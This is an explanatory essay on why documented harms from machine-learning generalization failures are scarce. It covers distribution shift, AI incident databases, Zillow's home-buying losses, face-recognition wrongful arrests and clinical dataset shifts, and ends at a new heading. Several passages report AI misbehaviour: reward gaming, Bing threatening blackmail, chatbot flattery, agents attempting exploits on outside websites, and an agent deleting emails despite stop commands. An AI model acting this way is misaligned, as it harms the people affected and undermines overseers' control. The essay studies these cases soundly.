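# Why documented real-world harms from machine learning generalization failures are scarce

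## Generalization failures and the public record of harm

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers give an algorithm a set of past cases, called the training data, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit those cases. The model is useful only if it also works on cases outside that set, which is called generalization. A generalization failure is an error or loss of accuracy on cases that differ from the training data.

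Researchers can easily produce generalization failures in tests, but few public records trace a particular injury, death or financial loss to one. This scarcity matters to the debate about alignment risk, the risk that capable AI systems will cause serious harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Part of the case for that risk rests on the expectation that systems will generalize badly, so a sceptic can fairly ask why so little harm has been documented.

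### Distribution shift

Generalization failures usually come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates this with a model that classifies coughs. Suppose hospital staff recorded the training coughs with a good microphone in a quiet room, and laboratory tests showed which patients had a certain infection. The developer then releases the model as a phone app, and people record their coughs on whatever phones they own.

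Write x for the sound of a cough and y for whether the person is infected. How often each combination occurs, p(x, y), splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three forms of shift according to which factor moves and which stays put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Cheap microphones and noisy kitchens produce sounds that were rare in the hospital recordings. Any given sound still means the same thing, but the model was trained on few examples of the sounds it now receives.

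In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the outcome rate p(y) changes while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x | y), stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives a medical example in which prevention makes an infection rarer but doesn't change the clinical picture of those who have it. Label shift fits problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as an infection causes a cough. Suppose a model catches 90% of infected people and clears 90% of healthy ones. If 200 of every 1,000 users are infected, it flags 180 of them along with 80 healthy people, so 69% of its positive results are right. If a vaccination campaign then reduces the number infected to 20 in 1,000, the same model flags 18 infected people and 98 healthy ones, and only about 16% of its positive results are right.

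Concept shift occurs when the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y | x), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same. The standard example is news sorting, where the same article is local news for one paper and world news for another. In the cough example, concept shift would occur if the virus mutated and stopped causing a dry cough just as a harmless cold started to cause one. The phones would record the same mix of sounds as before, but the model's answers would now be wrong. A developer who monitored only the recordings would not notice the problem, because detecting it would take new laboratory results.

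Real deployments tend to mix the three. A winter launch in a new country brings different phones, a different infection rate and perhaps different circulating viruses, all at once.

### Errors, wrong goals and harm

The cough model fails by performing its task less well. In goal misgeneralization, a system instead competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a robot might be trained to carry parcels to the loading bay in buildings where the loading bay always has a green lamp over the door. Going to the loading bay and going to the green lamp earn the same reward throughout training, so the robot may have learned either goal. In a building with green exit signs, it may still steer around every obstacle but leave the parcels at a fire exit. Alignment risk mostly concerns this second kind of failure, so a long list of cough misclassifications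 would bear on it only indirectly.

Either failure becomes a harm only if someone acts on the output and people end up worse off than they would have been without the model, or without the shift. If the app misses an infection but the doctor orders a laboratory test anyway, the error harms nobody. Harm can also occur without a generalization failure. The cough model missed 10% of infections before anything shifted, and a voice-cloning tool used for fraud works as the fraudster intends.

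An incident is an event that links an AI system's behaviour to actual harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The main databases differ in how they classify near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) files realised harms as incidents and plausible future ones as hazards, as defined in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its definition of harm covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the database's entry on Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

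### What the public record contains

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 with aviation's accident archives in mind (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Anyone can submit a report, and the database's *About* page invites submissions even "when in doubt". Human editors decide which reports count as incidents and group the coverage of each event under one numbered entry. In mid-2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions (2026, *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*). Most submissions were news articles, and most contributors had sent in a story they happened to come across. By mid-November, the newest entry on the database's home page was numbered 1828.

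A handful of people do much of this work. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so one editor's choices about what to look into shape the collection. Atherton (2026) acknowledges this in *AI Incident Roundup*. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that exists largely because Atherton searched the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Of the 148 entries, 27 involve scams and impersonation, 25 involve political influence operations, and 18 involve robotaxis, delivery robots, surgical navigation and other systems acting in the physical world.

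Unlike the AI Incident Database, which relies on editors, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies on software. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards the AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The process then repeats on the individual articles. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in mid-2026. By November it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined.

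That total is much larger than the AI Incident Database's, but that doesn't mean it is a fuller count of injuries and losses. The entries for 10 November 2026 include Qantas moving 850 jobs to an outsourcing firm, classed as an incident, and Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese optical components, classed as a hazard. One event can also become two entries if articles about it appear more than four days apart. The OECD thinks the monitor probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents.

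A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later opened to the public, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. It accepts submissions through a form, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and its reviewers are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and opaque systems. It had more than 1,000 entries according to an undated notice, beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that all such efforts are limited because no single actor can see every sign of harm. Regulators keep separate records, such as reports of injuries involving medical devices and the crash reports that US vehicle makers must file, for other purposes.

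A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover harm to many people. One entry concerns Discord, a chat platform whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Paeth and colleagues discuss another, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors had to decide whether to count the scandal as one event or as a separate event for each family.

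The collections are weakest on causes. The AI Incident Database records them using its *GMF* taxonomy (goals, methods and failures), which separates known technical causes from likely ones. The taxonomy covered 188 of more than 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that such databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to spot trends. Finding out why a system failed takes more detail than a news story usually contains.

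The AI Incident Database's closest label for generalization failures is "lack of capability or robustness", which it applies to 253 incidents. This category includes both systems that were never good enough for the job and systems that failed only on unfamiliar cases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, attributes 35% of incidents to malicious actors and 22% to the broader category of AI safety problems, failures and limitations. MIT also reports that the share due to lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. This is weak evidence that systems have improved, because a large increase in deepfake scams would shrink the share even if the number of failures were rising.

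Some entries look like generalization failures but aren't labeled as such. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a waterway. A month earlier a delivery robot in Chicago crashed into a bus shelter after reportedly failing to detect the glass. The entries' titles describe what happened but don't give the cause. Floods and glass walls may have been rare in the training data, a sensor may have been unable to detect them, or the developer may have made a poor decision about where the vehicles should go.

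### Hadshar's question

In September 2023 Rose Hadshar, a researcher collecting evidence on AI risk claims with the research group AI Impacts, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for examples of goal misgeneralization, deceptive alignment (a system feigning the right goals), specification gaming, power-seeking, self-preservation and self-improvement in deployed systems. *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* (rosehadshar, 2023) noted that good collections of misbehaving AI already existed, but that "almost all of the examples are from demos/toy environments". The incident databases contained many real events, but few were easy to connect with any claim about AI risk.

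The answers had little substance. Hadshar contributed the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that somebody had trained to move fast without triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. This is specification gaming, since the system satisfied the reward as written but not its intended purpose. The failure didn't require a distribution shift because the reward was already wrong during training.

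Two more examples involved Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insisted to a user that December 2022 was in the future and had told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him. Hadshar did not see how either one illustrated specification gaming. They might be cases of unintended generalization, but outsiders could not tell without knowing what Microsoft had trained the chatbot to do. Another commenter offered Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model set its own subgoals and often produced plans to earn money or gain Twitter followers, and tentatively suggested that chatbots flatter users because human graders reward them for it. A third doubted that the search mattered much for persuasion and predicted that people would find simple demonstrations almost as compelling.

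None of the misbehaviour by deployed systems described in the thread injured anyone or cost anyone money, and nobody offered a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

More real-world incidents have now been documented. In October 2026, AI agents in a safety-testing firm's evaluations attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation outside the test. The OECD's monitor lists a June 2026 breach of an Australian health department website by an OpenAI agent. An agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta and continued despite commands to stop. These events happened outside toy environments, and two of them involved real or attempted intrusions. They are closer to what Hadshar was asking for than the example of a vacuum cleaner driving backwards. But an agent that breaks into a website may have learned the wrong goal in training,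 misread its instructions, or followed them too literally. Epoch did not name the models in its report because it had not verified which ones were involved. Hadshar's observation therefore holds in a narrower form, since real events are now plentiful but public accounts that trace one to a generalization failure are still scarce.

### From harms to records

The number of reported cases is a poor measure of how much harm occurs or whether the danger is growing. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, citing the AI Incident Database, that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how often people report harms, how often harm occurs per use, and how much use there is. This last quantity, exposure, is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, patients scored or conversations held.

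Their study of chatbots compares growth in use with growth in reported harm. They estimate that 64 million people in the United States used conversational AI for emotional support in 2024 and 88 million in 2025, a rise of roughly 40%. Over the same period, matching self-harm incidents in the OECD data rose from 8 to 55. Harm seems to have grown faster than use, but they have only low to medium confidence in the harm trend, partly because people had become more alert to the problem.

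Even a correct harm rate would not predict the number of entries, because most harms have to get past several obstacles before anyone can count them. Mengesha and colleagues list six: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture by a database, and a fit with the database's definitions. Folding recording into disclosure, and the definitions into capture, leaves four filters. They write that biases along the way compound multiplicatively but give no equation. A simple one would be:

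expected records = exposure × harm rate × P(detection) × P(attribution) × P(disclosure and reporting) × P(capture)

Each probability applies only to the harms that got through the filter before it, so the formula does not assume that the filters are independent. The product of the four is the documentation probability, the chance that a harm that occurs enters the public record as a generalization failure. Attribution therefore requires more here than in the original list, where recognising an AI failure is enough. Someone must establish both that the model caused the harm and that the shift caused the model's error.

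If people use the cough app 2 million times after the shift and one use in 2,000 leads to harm (both numbers are invented), that makes 1,000 harms.

| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Harms remaining |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | The app clears an infected patient, and someone later notices that treatment came too late | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | An investigator connects the delay with the app, and the app's error with the new microphones | 0.2 | 60 |
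| Disclosure and reporting | The clinic or the company keeps a record and tells a regulator, a court or a journalist | 0.3 | 18 |
| Capture | A database picks up the report, and the event fits its definition | 0.5 | 9 |

None of these rates is extreme, and 991 of the 1,000 harms still vanish. The documentation probability is 0.009.

Estimating the number of harms from the number of records is much harder, because nobody knows the four pass rates. Someone who knew them could work back from the nine records to the 1,000 harms. But if each rate were twice as high as assumed, nine records would imply about 63 harms, and if each were half as high, they would imply 16,000. Being unsure of each rate by a factor of two in either direction therefore gives a 256-fold range in the estimate.

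The formula also assumes that each harm produces at most one record, but the OECD's monitor can split one event into two entries, and a single entry can represent thousands of victims. Pass rates also vary with the kind of harm. A fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates has a good chance of passing every filter, at least as an AI incident. The chance is much lower in a case Mengesha and colleagues describe, where a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

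## Three explanations for the thin record

There are three possible explanations for why few public records trace a harm to a generalization failure. The first is rarity: there may be few such harms. The second is filtering: the harms may occur but drop out at one of the four filters before anyone can count them. The third is relabelling: the harms may already be on record, in company accounts, court files and recall notices that describe them in other terms. All three can be partly true, and the mix probably differs between a hospital and a police department.

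### Rarity

The most developed case that these harms are rare comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change society over decades, and they weren't trying to explain the incident databases. But most of their reasons for expecting slow change are also reasons to expect little harm so far.

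Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that exposure is limited is a list they compiled of about 50 uses of predictive models to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most of these models used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small set of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods were rare, and none of the models were transformers, the kind behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the slow adoption of complex models to safety. Testers find it harder to anticipate every condition that a complex model will meet, so organisations with a lot to lose are slower to adopt one, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further.

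Developers who do go ahead have to move gradually. Self-driving software improves through a cycle of driving, collecting data from harder conditions, and training on it. A chess program can run a similar cycle in hours by playing against itself, but cars needed more than two decades because each step on public roads had to be reasonably safe. This pace gives some protection against distribution shift. A company that expands one district at a time meets only a few new conditions at each step and can retrain the model before going further.

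Companies also lose money when they are careless about safety. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise, a more aggressive rival of Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every output, because that person tends to start approving outputs without checking them. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading when markets fall too fast.

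The finding about regression is weaker evidence that failures are rare than it seems. Regressions also lose accuracy when the population changes, so an agency that avoids neural networks still faces distribution shift. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that testing misses some problems. Their examples include a hospital sepsis model, the Bing chatbot, whose developers evidently did not expect long conversations, and an image generator that Google seemingly never tested on historical figures. They add that the chatbot and the image generator were not highly consequential applications, which fits their view that the riskiest uses come last. Some of their figures date from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Consumer use has grown since then, as Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for emotional support show.

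Richard Hanania (2026) argues in *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?* that new technologies nearly always bring risk, and that the risk usually shows itself quickly. People died as soon as cars, aeroplanes and railways came into use. Machine learning has been in wide use for years, so by this argument, if generalization failures were killing or ruining people on any scale, the deaths and losses would be visible by now. Hanania also suggests that tests produce alarming behaviour so readily because most of the more worrying AI security incidents resemble a crash test of a car without its seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking. If deployed systems keep their protections, failures could be common in tests and still cause few injuries in real use.

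Hanania's argument works best for harms that are easy to see. In 1900, a witness who saw a car hit a pedestrian could count the death without knowing why the car had failed to stop. If the record had included only deaths that an engineer had traced to a particular grade of brake steel, early cars would look far safer than they were. Recording a generalization failure requires that kind of tracing. Hanania also excludes medical and health discoveries, and that exception may cover hospital models. The patients these models harm are already ill, and some would have got worse anyway.

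### Filtering

Researchers who study incidents tend to start with how harms get recorded. Mengesha and colleagues' list of obstacles implies that a voluntary system that depends on news coverage should be expected to record few incidents, whatever the true number of harms. Such a system should be especially likely to miss generalization failures, because the victims often don't know that anything happened, unlike victims of a stolen password or a faked voice.

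Medical device surveillance has a similar weakness. In the United States, it relies heavily on manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians to report injuries that a device may have caused, so someone has to suspect the device first. A nurse has an obvious reason to suspect an infusion pump that jams, but when a risk score is too low, the only visible result may be a patient who deteriorates, as seriously ill patients often do.

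Some clinical researchers have designed procedures around this problem. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to set up a committee that regularly checks each model for signs of shift, and to give front-line staff a way to flag suspicious outputs. They also suggest running a model in a new clinic with its outputs hidden from clinicians before anyone acts on them. Together, these steps would catch failures that never produce an injury report. The advice would be largely redundant if ordinary reporting already caught these failures.

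Filtering can explain almost any record, because someone who believes in hidden harms can always attribute missing reports to another filter. The explanation therefore needs evidence from outside the incident databases, ideally from studies that follow up the people a model scored. It is also less plausible for the worst harms, since a hundred deaths in one hospital in one week would bring in investigators, even if they didn't know at first that a model was involved.

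### Relabelling

Harms from generalization failures may also be on record under other labels. Institutions record losses and injuries for their own purposes, which rarely include finding out whether a model was given unfamiliar data. Accountants record a fall in the value of an asset. Courts sort disputes by legal claim, such as false arrest or securities fraud, and regulators file recalls under the product and its defect. When a nurse follows a model's wrong recommendation, a hospital may record it as "user error". A search of these records for "distribution shift" will therefore find little, even if they contain many examples.

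This explanation is the easiest to check because the files exist and many are public. But a harm found in another archive counts as a documented generalization failure only if the file contains evidence of a distribution shift. Without that evidence, it adds only to the list of harms that involve AI. Zillow's losses on houses, the wrongful arrests that followed face recognition matches and a catalogue of shifts in clinical data show how often a harm and evidence of a shift appear together.

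### Zillow's home-buying losses

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, decided to buy houses for cash, renovate them and resell them. The business, Zillow Offers, based its bids on an algorithm and input from pricing analysts. It grew very fast in 2021. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its staff, or roughly 1,600 people. The mistake hurt shareholders and employees but benefited owners who had sold to Zillow at too high a price.

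The evidence for a shift is reasonable but comes largely from Zillow itself. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed unpredictability in house prices that "far exceeds what we anticipated". A spokesperson told CNN Business (*Zillow's home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*) that the difficulty was forecasting prices three to six months ahead while values were changing faster than ever. The background supports this account, since the pandemic briefly froze the housing market and an unprecedented rise in prices followed. A model trained on calmer years would have seen few examples of such rapid growth, which is covariate shift. If the same house also began to sell for a different price than past sales implied, that is concept shift.

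A bad forecast doesn't prove that a model failed to generalize. House prices may be hard to predict half a year ahead, so a company could lose money on a large bet even if its model was as accurate as the available information allowed. Showing that the model failed to generalize would require comparing its errors before and after the market changed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025) comes closest to providing that comparison. It quotes Zillow's statement that the algorithm's "observed error rate" had been far more volatile than expected, which suggests a change over time, but it gives no figures.

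The main rival cause is that people overrode the algorithm. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises shareholders' allegations against the company. Zillow Offers had fallen behind its competitors, so managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% under a programme called Project Ketchup. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The programme also cut the rates Zillow paid contractors, and many of them then turned down work. Houses waited for renovation, holding costs rose, and the company became more exposed to a market slowdown. Zillow attributed a pause in buying to this backlog in October 2021, two weeks before it blamed its forecasts.

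By a rough calculation, the overrides alone could explain most of the $304 million write-down if managers had added the full 7% to every offer. Divided among the 9,680 homes Zillow bought that quarter, the write-down comes to about $31,000 each. Zillow planned to sell around 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and a 7% increase on a $400,000 offer is $28,000. But 7% was the maximum, and the average increase may have been much lower. Separating the managers' share of the write-down from the model's would require the original bid for each house.

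The causes may also be linked. According to the shareholders, managers intervened because they thought the model was pricing homes too low for the market at the time. A model trained on data from a period of slower growth could easily make that error. If so, the market shift led the algorithm to underbid, managers overcorrected, and the company then overpaid. A database editor could reasonably classify that sequence as either a generalization failure or a management decision.

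The lawsuit will probably not settle whether Zillow's loss was a generalization failure. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October 2026 to pay shareholders $212.5 million, subject to court approval. The case was about whether Zillow had misled investors, and a settlement spares both sides a trial. Zillow partly supports the relabelling explanation, because a large loss involving a pricing model is on public record as a write-down and a securities case. But the record still lacks the evidence needed to show that the loss was a generalization failure.

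### Arrests after face recognition matches

In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint after a face recognition system wrongly matched her in a case from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

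The harm in these cases is unusually clear because recognizing it does not require a statistical comparison. Alain Vizcay Osorio was wrongly jailed after police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. He showed that he was not in the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

The evidence for a shift is much weaker. A shift is plausible, since developers might train a system mainly on sharp, well-lit portraits and police might then give it a blurred still from a ceiling camera. The training images might also include too few faces of a certain age or ethnicity. But a wrong match alone doesn't establish either problem. An investigator would need to know what the training images looked like, how the police photograph differed from them, and whether the system would have avoided the error with a better photograph.

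A false match can also occur without any shift. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons, and detectives compare a thief's photograph with a gallery of 10 million faces. They should expect about 10 false matches, and more with a larger gallery, because it would contain more lookalikes. If the thief's face isn't in the gallery, every match is wrong, even though the system is performing exactly as it did in testing.

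The lawsuits focus on a different cause, the police's conduct after a match. In the Osorio case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The complaint says that the department's own policy treated matches only as leads. Lipps likewise accuses the police of treating a match as probable cause without other evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). In a case in Reno, Nevada, the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers (Burt, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026).

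This emphasis follows from the law. Osorio is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and can win by showing that the detective lacked good grounds, whatever caused the software's error. The plaintiff therefore has little reason to pay an expert to study the training data, and the city has a strong incentive to settle before anyone does. Courts may keep documenting wrongful arrests in detail for years without establishing whether any of them involved a distribution shift.

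Filtering probably lowers the count as well. The known cases come from people who learned that software had produced the lead, could prove their innocence and found a lawyer. Someone who accepted a plea bargain without hearing about the match would not be counted. The arrests are also evidence against one version of the rarity explanation, that harms are rare because people check a model's outputs before acting on them. Florence had a rule requiring such a check, and the detective allegedly did not follow it.

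### Clinical dataset shifts

The hospital evidence has the opposite gap. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article sorts shifts into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour, and gives published examples of each. In several of these examples, researchers isolated the cause far more precisely than any court has for Zillow or the police.

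Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma detector on the same skin lesions before and after someone marked them with a surgical pen. The model's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears, differed by up to 40 percentage points depending on the marking. The lesions had not changed, so the ink must have caused the difference. A fall from 90% to 50%, for instance, would raise false alarms among 1,000 harmless moles from 100 to 500. Dermatologists, family doctors and patients mark moles at different rates, so the same product could perform very differently for each group.

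Nestor and colleagues found a similarly clear cause for a failure in intensive care. Their model used laboratory tests and vital signs to predict which patients would die, and its accuracy fell suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded the same measurements in a subtly different way. When the researchers adjusted the model's inputs to account for this, the model worked with both systems, which was strong evidence that the software change had caused the failure.

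Other examples compare a model's performance in two settings. CC-Cruiser, a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts, was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study and less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. Norgeot and colleagues built a model at a university hospital to predict how rheumatoid arthritis would progress, then tried it at a public hospital that serves poorer patients. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, fell from 0.91 to 0.74. Random guessing would give 0.5.

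These comparisons leave more room for other causes than the pen marks do. A model can look accurate in a small pilot by luck, then do worse in a larger trial even if the patients are similar. Several other entries in the catalogue don't describe a model's failure. One concerns clinicians who had to learn how to read a more sensitive blood test for heart attacks. In another, Ellis and colleagues studied the insurance claims of more than 18 million adults when the United States changed its diagnostic coding system. The recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20%. This is strong evidence that the data shifted, but only a reason to suspect that models trained on the old codes might fail.

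Finlayson and colleagues list losses of accuracy and predicted risks that drifted away from actual rates, but they trace no patient's injury to any of them. Supporters of the rarity explanation can say that this is how testing should work, because researchers found the weaknesses and hospitals could then fix them. Supporters of the filtering explanation can reply that a study of accuracy would not find an injured patient even if there were hundreds. The catalogue fits both explanations because it doesn't show how often doctors acted on the wrong outputs.

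Documenting a harmful generalization failure takes evidence of both the harm and the distribution shift behind it, and different people collect each for different reasons. Lawyers and accountants establish who lost what, while researchers with access to a model and its data establish why it erred. Zillow's accounts and the arrest lawsuits document the harm well but leave the shift uncertain, whereas in the best clinical examples the shift is well documented and the harm is unknown. Even if harms were fairly common, the record would stay thin as long as these groups seldom examined the same event.

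### How to tell the explanations apart

An audit of a deployed model is the best way to separate rarity from filtering. It follows up the people the model scored and estimates what would have happened to them without it. This can reveal harms that nobody had noticed, which a search of existing files cannot do. Searching other archives is a better test of relabelling, provided that the searchers can also obtain the model's technical records. The Zillow case and the arrests suggest that they will find harms much more easily than distribution shifts.

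The effect of compulsory reporting is harder to interpret. Any new duty to report will bring in minor events, so an increase in reports would be evidence against the harms being rare only if the new cases were serious and numerous relative to how much the systems are used. If the number of reports barely changed, the harms might be rare, or the people required to report might not have noticed them.

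| Explanation | If someone audits a deployed model | If reporting becomes compulsory | If researchers search other archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | The model stays accurate in use, or staff and safeguards catch its extra errors before anyone is worse off. | Reports of near misses and minor harms increase, but serious harms stay few relative to exposure. | Few files describe a serious harm in which a model's output mattered, and other causes explain most of those. |
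| Filtering | The auditor finds people who were worse off because of the model and whom nobody had reported. | Serious reports increase sharply if people had noticed harms and kept quiet. They barely increase if nobody had noticed. | Few cases turn up, because most harms never reached any archive. |
| Relabelling | The harms that the auditor finds already appear in complaints, insurance claims or accounts, with no mention of a shift. | Reports increase, but many describe events that courts, insurers or regulators already had on file. | Many cases turn up, and technical records connect a good share of them to a shift. |

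## Harms nobody notices because there is no comparison

An audit of a deployed model has to estimate something that nobody can observe. A harm is a difference between two outcomes, and only one of them ever happens. Imagine a patient with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The hospital's warning model gives the patient a low score, and the patient dies. Let Y(actual) be 1 for a death and 0 for survival, and let Y(alternative) be the same patient's outcome under some other arrangement. Then

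harm = Y(actual) − Y(alternative)

The hospital knows what happened to a patient under the care they received, but it has no record of what would have happened under different care. A patient who died might have died anyway. Researchers can sometimes estimate the average difference across many patients by finding a similar group who received the alternative care, but they have to specify which alternative they mean.

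### Three baselines

In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients in a year and 90 of them die. Its warning model has become less accurate since the hospital opened a cancer ward, because cancer patients were rare in the training data.

| Baseline | Deaths under the baseline | Extra deaths in reality | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No model: the hospital never installed one | 100 | −10 | Was the model worth installing? |
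| No shift: the model is as accurate on the new patients as it was on the old ones | 80 | +10 | What did the generalization failure cost? |
| Unaided staff: the hospital switches the model off now | 105 | −15 | Should the hospital keep using it? |

The model saves ten lives a year compared with never having installed it, but it would save twenty without the distribution shift. A hospital that compared itself only with the years before it had the model would see fewer deaths and conclude that all was well. To measure the harm from the generalization failure, it would need to know how many patients would have died without the shift, and that baseline is the hardest to observe. A researcher may find a hospital without the model, but not one where the same model is used on the same cancer patients and is unaffected by the shift.

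Switching a model off may not restore the situation before it arrived, because staff can lose skills they no longer practise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopy in which doctors began to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the fall. If the AI did cause it, comparing the software with today's unaided staff would overstate its usefulness.

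### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes an institution can't observe the outcomes that would reveal its mistakes. The recorded outcomes that developers use to train or check a model, called labels, are selective when they exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court can find out whether a released defendant appears for trial or commits another crime, but if it follows a risk model, it never learns which of the people it detained would have caused no trouble. Lenders see repayments only from the applicants they approve, so if a shift made a credit model reject sound borrowers, its record on approved loans might not change. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare agencies, which observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only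 in the cases they choose to investigate.

In medicine, selective labels can make a model's ranking of patients worse than random. Doctors check for blocked heart arteries by threading a tube into them, but only in patients they already suspect of having a blockage. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports on three models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had this test. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would need a stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, the researchers had to use a substitute outcome, major cardiac events over the next 30 days, and the AUROC was 0.38 to 0.48. Not every missed heart problem leads to such an event, so the two sets of AUROCs aren't strictly comparable. But a value below 0.5 means that untested patients who had events tended to receive lower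 scores than those who did not.

Schubert and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, and a simplified example shows how it works. Say that 10% of patients have a heart disease that leaves no trace on an ECG. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 90% of those with the hidden disease, because of their chest pain or blood results, and 10% of everyone else. The odds of hidden disease are then

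tested: (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1, or a 50% chance

untested: (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1/81, or about a 1% chance

Now suppose that doctors test nearly all patients with abnormal ECGs, whatever their other symptoms, and that 40% of these patients have heart disease. A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG signals a higher risk (50%) than an abnormal one (40%). Among untested patients, the true rates are about 1% for normal ECGs and 40% for abnormal ones, so the model ranks these patients backwards. This is a form of concept shift, because a normal ECG implies a different risk in each group. The hospital can't see the error because it has no labels for the untested patients.

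The experiments support this explanation. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur without changes on the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.31 among untested patients. Models trained on heart attacks that show up on the ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 in the same group.

### Predictions that make themselves true

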